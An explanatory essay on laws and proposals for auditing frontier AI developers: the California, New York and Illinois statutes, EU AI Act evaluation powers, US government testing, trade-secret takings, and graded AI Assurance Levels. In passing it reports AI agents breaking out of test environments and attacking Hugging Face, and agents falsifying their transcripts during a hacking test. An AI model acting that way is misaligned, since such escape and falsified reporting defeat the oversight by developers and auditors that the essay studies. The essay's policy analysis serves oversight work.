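A computer must also be able to evaluate the statement. A company could write a program that converts test scores into the words "low risk" and prove that it had run the program correctly, but the program's thresholds would still reflect someone's judgment. In principle, Anthropic could prove the benchmark scores of its unreleased models, but not METR's guess that AI caused most of the recent acceleration, because that depends on what would have happened without AI.

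## Rules for frontier audits: new laws and proposed assurance levels

No program can prove a judgment about catastrophic risk, so someone has to read the confidential evidence and form a view. At Anthropic and OpenAI, contracts determine who does this and how much the public learns. Legislators have begun to set some of these terms.

### What California and New York require

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

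The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that could kill more than 50 people. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the part outside evaluators played. They do not have to publish the evidence behind the summaries, and the law sets no minimum role for the evaluators.

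Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. About every three months, the developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. These summaries could inform officials about models that the public never sees, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. The developer must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Officials may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

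It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would have counted as a critical safety incident. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts during a hacking test, and lawyers could argue over whether this met each condition.

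The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Earlier drafts required third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The attorney general can sue large developers that break the Act's main rules. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will implement the Act and can consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York could demand more disclosure without passing another law.

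The three states have the same redaction rule. A developer that has to publish a document may remove information from it only if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. Anthropic's right to redact METR's November assessment was much broader, since it covered all non-public information.

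However, the developer decides what meets the test, and no official routinely checks. An attorney general who sued could compare the two versions, which is presumably why developers must keep the original. In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developer these duties could cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

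### The Illinois audit

The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois is the first state to require an outside check. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The law does not set up licensing for auditors or limit how many years a developer can keep the same one. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although AI auditing has hardly any standards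 of its own yet.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the law. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Cybergenetics offered similar conditions for inspecting TrueAllele's source code, and judges in New Jersey found them unusually harsh. In Illinois, the developer could argue that the law expressly permits such conditions, and the auditor could answer that strict limits on notes conflict with the right to see everything reasonably necessary.

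The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor does not have to decide whether the models are safe, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. Publishing the framework partly makes up for this, because outsiders can judge whether its promises are good enough and criticise them. The auditor checks whether the developer keeps those promises, which outsiders cannot see.

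The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the requirements, the audit's method, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". If the auditor reported that staff had skipped a safety test, the developer would struggle to justify removing that finding, though it could perhaps remove details of the test.

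State officials receive the same redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no Illinois body has an explicit right to the full report. The law exempts any unredacted copy in officials' possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, regulators automatically receive the complete audit report. Cooley (2026) sees both laws as part of a move from self-reporting to outside verification, but Illinois has copied only part of the European model. The Illinois law also doesn't specify whether an auditor may tell readers that a redaction hides something important, as METR may under its October agreement with Anthropic.

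A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The state can instead accept compliance with a federal standard that requires audits at least as strict. According to DLA Piper, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", and independent audits are among the ideas under consideration.

### The European Commission as a confidential reader

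The EU's AI Act gives the regulator much more information than the public. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training and keep technical documentation that the European Commission's AI Office can request. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified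 evaluator and cannot find one.

| | Public information | Confidential information for officials | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | None required |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in New York | Yearly audit from 2028 |
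| European Union | Summary of training content; some summaries of safety reports | Full frameworks and model reports from companies that signed the code; whatever else the Commission lawfully requests | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions; evaluation by the Commission |

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules on general-purpose models. According to its *Article 92* page, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission has also adopted procedural rules for these evaluations. An earlier draft of those rules covered model weights and the computers that host them, according to MLex's *AI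 developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission resemble court-appointed experts who examine source code, in that the company does not choose them and cannot dismiss them. A company cannot justify refusing a valid request by citing trade secrecy, because the Act requires the officials and experts who receive the secrets to keep them confidential. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

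The public gains much less, because Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds. An outsider may learn only whether the Commission took action. If it took none, it may have found no problem, or it may never have evaluated the model. A regulator could remove much of this doubt by listing the models it had evaluated and the kind of access it had used.

The Commission's first test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information about models that had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems, as Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reported. On December 6 the Commission was "currently assessing" their replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*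 (2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model. If the exclusion applies to them, the Commission has the least authority over unreleased models, which are also the hardest for outsiders to examine. The Commission could answer that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents had plainly reached the real world, even though OpenAI had not intended this.

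### Government tests under unpublished rules

The U.S. federal government also tests models in confidence. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises the executive order of June 2, 2026, that led to the current arrangement. Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) reports that White House officials reviewed a voluntary testing framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early August. Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release, and in return the government promises confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. Goryachev also reports that one threshold in the framework is classified.

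In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. It is reasonable to keep some test results secret, since a description of how a model helped plan a cyberattack could help an attacker. The case for hiding the rules is weaker, since publishing them need not reveal any company's secrets. If outsiders don't know what the government tests for, how long it spends testing or what happens when a model does badly, then knowing that a model went through the process gives them almost no evidence that it is safe.

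On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate agreement that covers audits by private bodies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

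This is a strange standard for an audit, because a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still be dangerous, and often only the company has a record of what they intended. The pledge is also not binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "police yourselves". But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning the accord into regulation. The companies could hardly object to the idea of outside audits after signing it.

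### When forced disclosure becomes a taking

The U.S. Constitution may limit what such laws can require. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. The law allowed the agency to publish much of this data and to use it when considering competitors' applications. The Court asked what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each piece of data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data the company marked as a trade secret, and violating that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before or after that period, because the law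 gave no such guarantee. Even for data submitted in the protected years, it could seek compensation but could not stop the disclosure.

For AI, this reasoning favours laws that set disclosure terms in advance. A developer that submits an audit report knowing that the state will publish it can hardly claim to have expected secrecy. The reasoning also makes promises of confidentiality hard to reverse. California has told developers that their incident reports are exempt from public records requests. If a later legislature required the publication of reports already on file, the state might have to compensate developers for any trade secrets in them.

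The Court treated permission to sell pesticides as a valuable government benefit that Monsanto received in exchange for its data. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, it refused to treat permission to sell ordinary produce the same way. AI developers can therefore reply that offering a chatbot is an ordinary business, while a state can answer that the most capable models are closer to dangerous chemicals. Tobacco companies won a similar case in 2002, when a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made their ingredient lists public.

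xAI sued in December 2025 over a different California law, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The company claimed that the law takes its trade secrets and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit, finding that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that it was likely to win. The ruling did not finally decide the constitutional question, and a company that identified a specific secret would have a stronger case.

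The laws on frontier models are less exposed to this legal challenge because they let developers redact trade secrets. But this exemption also means that the laws cannot force a developer to publish a true trade secret, however important it is to safety. Giving auditors confidential access avoids most of the problem, because a secret keeps its value if the auditor does not pass it on.

### Four levels of assurance

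None of these laws says how much confidence an audit should give. An Illinois auditor could spend two weeks reading documents or a year inside the company, and both could sign a report finding substantial compliance. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell such audits apart:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor has to assume |
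|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, sometimes a few months | API access to several versions of a model; some documents and interviews | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; samples of training logs; compute records; unredacted safety arguments; staff in several departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
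| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; any process or relevant employee | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps in a company's documents. It reveals little about the company beyond the system under test. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. They regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and want it to become the minimum for frontier AI. METR's ten days with Claude Mythos 5.1 would probably count as AAL-1.

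At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather directly. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one people use. These checks can expose careless work and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss a secret training run or a sustained effort to hide something. Such an audit might cost $1 million or more. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

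AAL-3 is meant to catch most deliberate concealment. Auditors could examine any part of the company and would compare its declared training runs with records of all its computing. Several accredited auditors would take part, paid by someone other than the company. A very suspicious reader might still not rely on the result when the stakes were extremely high, because the company could have tampered with the monitoring equipment.

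AAL-4 resembles the verification of an arms control treaty. Inspectors would take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering and offer rewards to employees who revealed hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level for an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with significant investment. Both would cost several million dollars a year.

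A real audit may not fit a single level. METR's November assessment of Anthropic included the interviews and compute data associated with AAL-2, but readers still had to rely on Anthropic's own scores for its unreleased models. A single grade could hide this difference, so an auditor would do better to grade each main conclusion separately.

### Grading an invented audit

Suppose a company claims that every AI agent it used internally this year first passed a test for sabotage. An auditor spends four months at the company, which supplies a list of 30 agents. The auditor picks six at random, reads their approval records, repeats the test on each and interviews staff in four departments. All six had passed the test before the company used them.

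This is roughly an AAL-2 audit. The auditor gathered direct evidence but looked at only part of the company. If three of the 30 agents had skipped the test, the chance that a random sample of six would include none of them is

(27 × 26 × 25 × 24 × 23 × 22) / (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25) ≈ 50%

Checking all 30 would remove this risk but would not raise the audit to AAL-3, because the company wrote the list and could have left off the agents that skipped the test. For AAL-3, the auditor would need continuous records of the company's computing, which would show any agent missing from the list. For AAL-4, the auditor would also need evidence that nobody had altered those records or run agents on hidden machines.

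The audit would fall to AAL-1 if the auditor had spent three weeks testing one agent through an API and accepted a signed statement about the other 29. In every version the auditor could publish the same sentence, "We found no agent that had skipped the test." Readers could learn from the grade what else they had to believe, but not whether the test could detect sabotage reliably, unless the auditor had examined that too.

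### Trust in the auditor

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot reach these levels using public information. Public documents rarely show the exact conditions of a test, whether its results apply more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. Much of the risk also comes from things that testing a released product would not reveal, such as how a company uses its models internally and who can overrule a safety decision. If an auditor can see everything but publish only part of it, a company has less reason to withhold sensitive material.

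When information is too sensitive to share with the whole audit team, they suggest showing it to a few members on the company's premises or having an AI system summarise it. AI summaries add a source of error, as METR found when its analysis agents misread transcripts at OpenAI. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when something important changes, because a finding about one version of a system may be out of date within days.

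The main objection to assurance levels is that they shift the reader's trust from the company to the auditor, who must correctly report how much the audit relied on the company's honesty. An auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to call an AAL-1 audit AAL-2, and readers cannot catch the exaggeration if the terms of access are confidential.

The proposal answers part of this objection. Auditors at AAL-2 would need accreditation and would disclose their terms of engagement. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself, much as PCAOB inspectors do for financial audits. Using several auditors also helps, since a company would have to mislead or win over all of them. The protection is weaker if the auditors share methods, funders or former colleagues, as people who work on AI safety often do. Many of the proposal's writers work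 for organisations that carry out such audits, including AVERI, METR, Apollo and Transluce. They know the work well, and their organisations would benefit if governments made these audits compulsory.

Better oversight of auditors mainly addresses dishonesty and careless work. Cotra's worry about judgment would remain even at AAL-4. Even if inspectors established beyond reasonable doubt that a company had declared every training run, competent experts could still disagree about whether the resulting models were safe to use.
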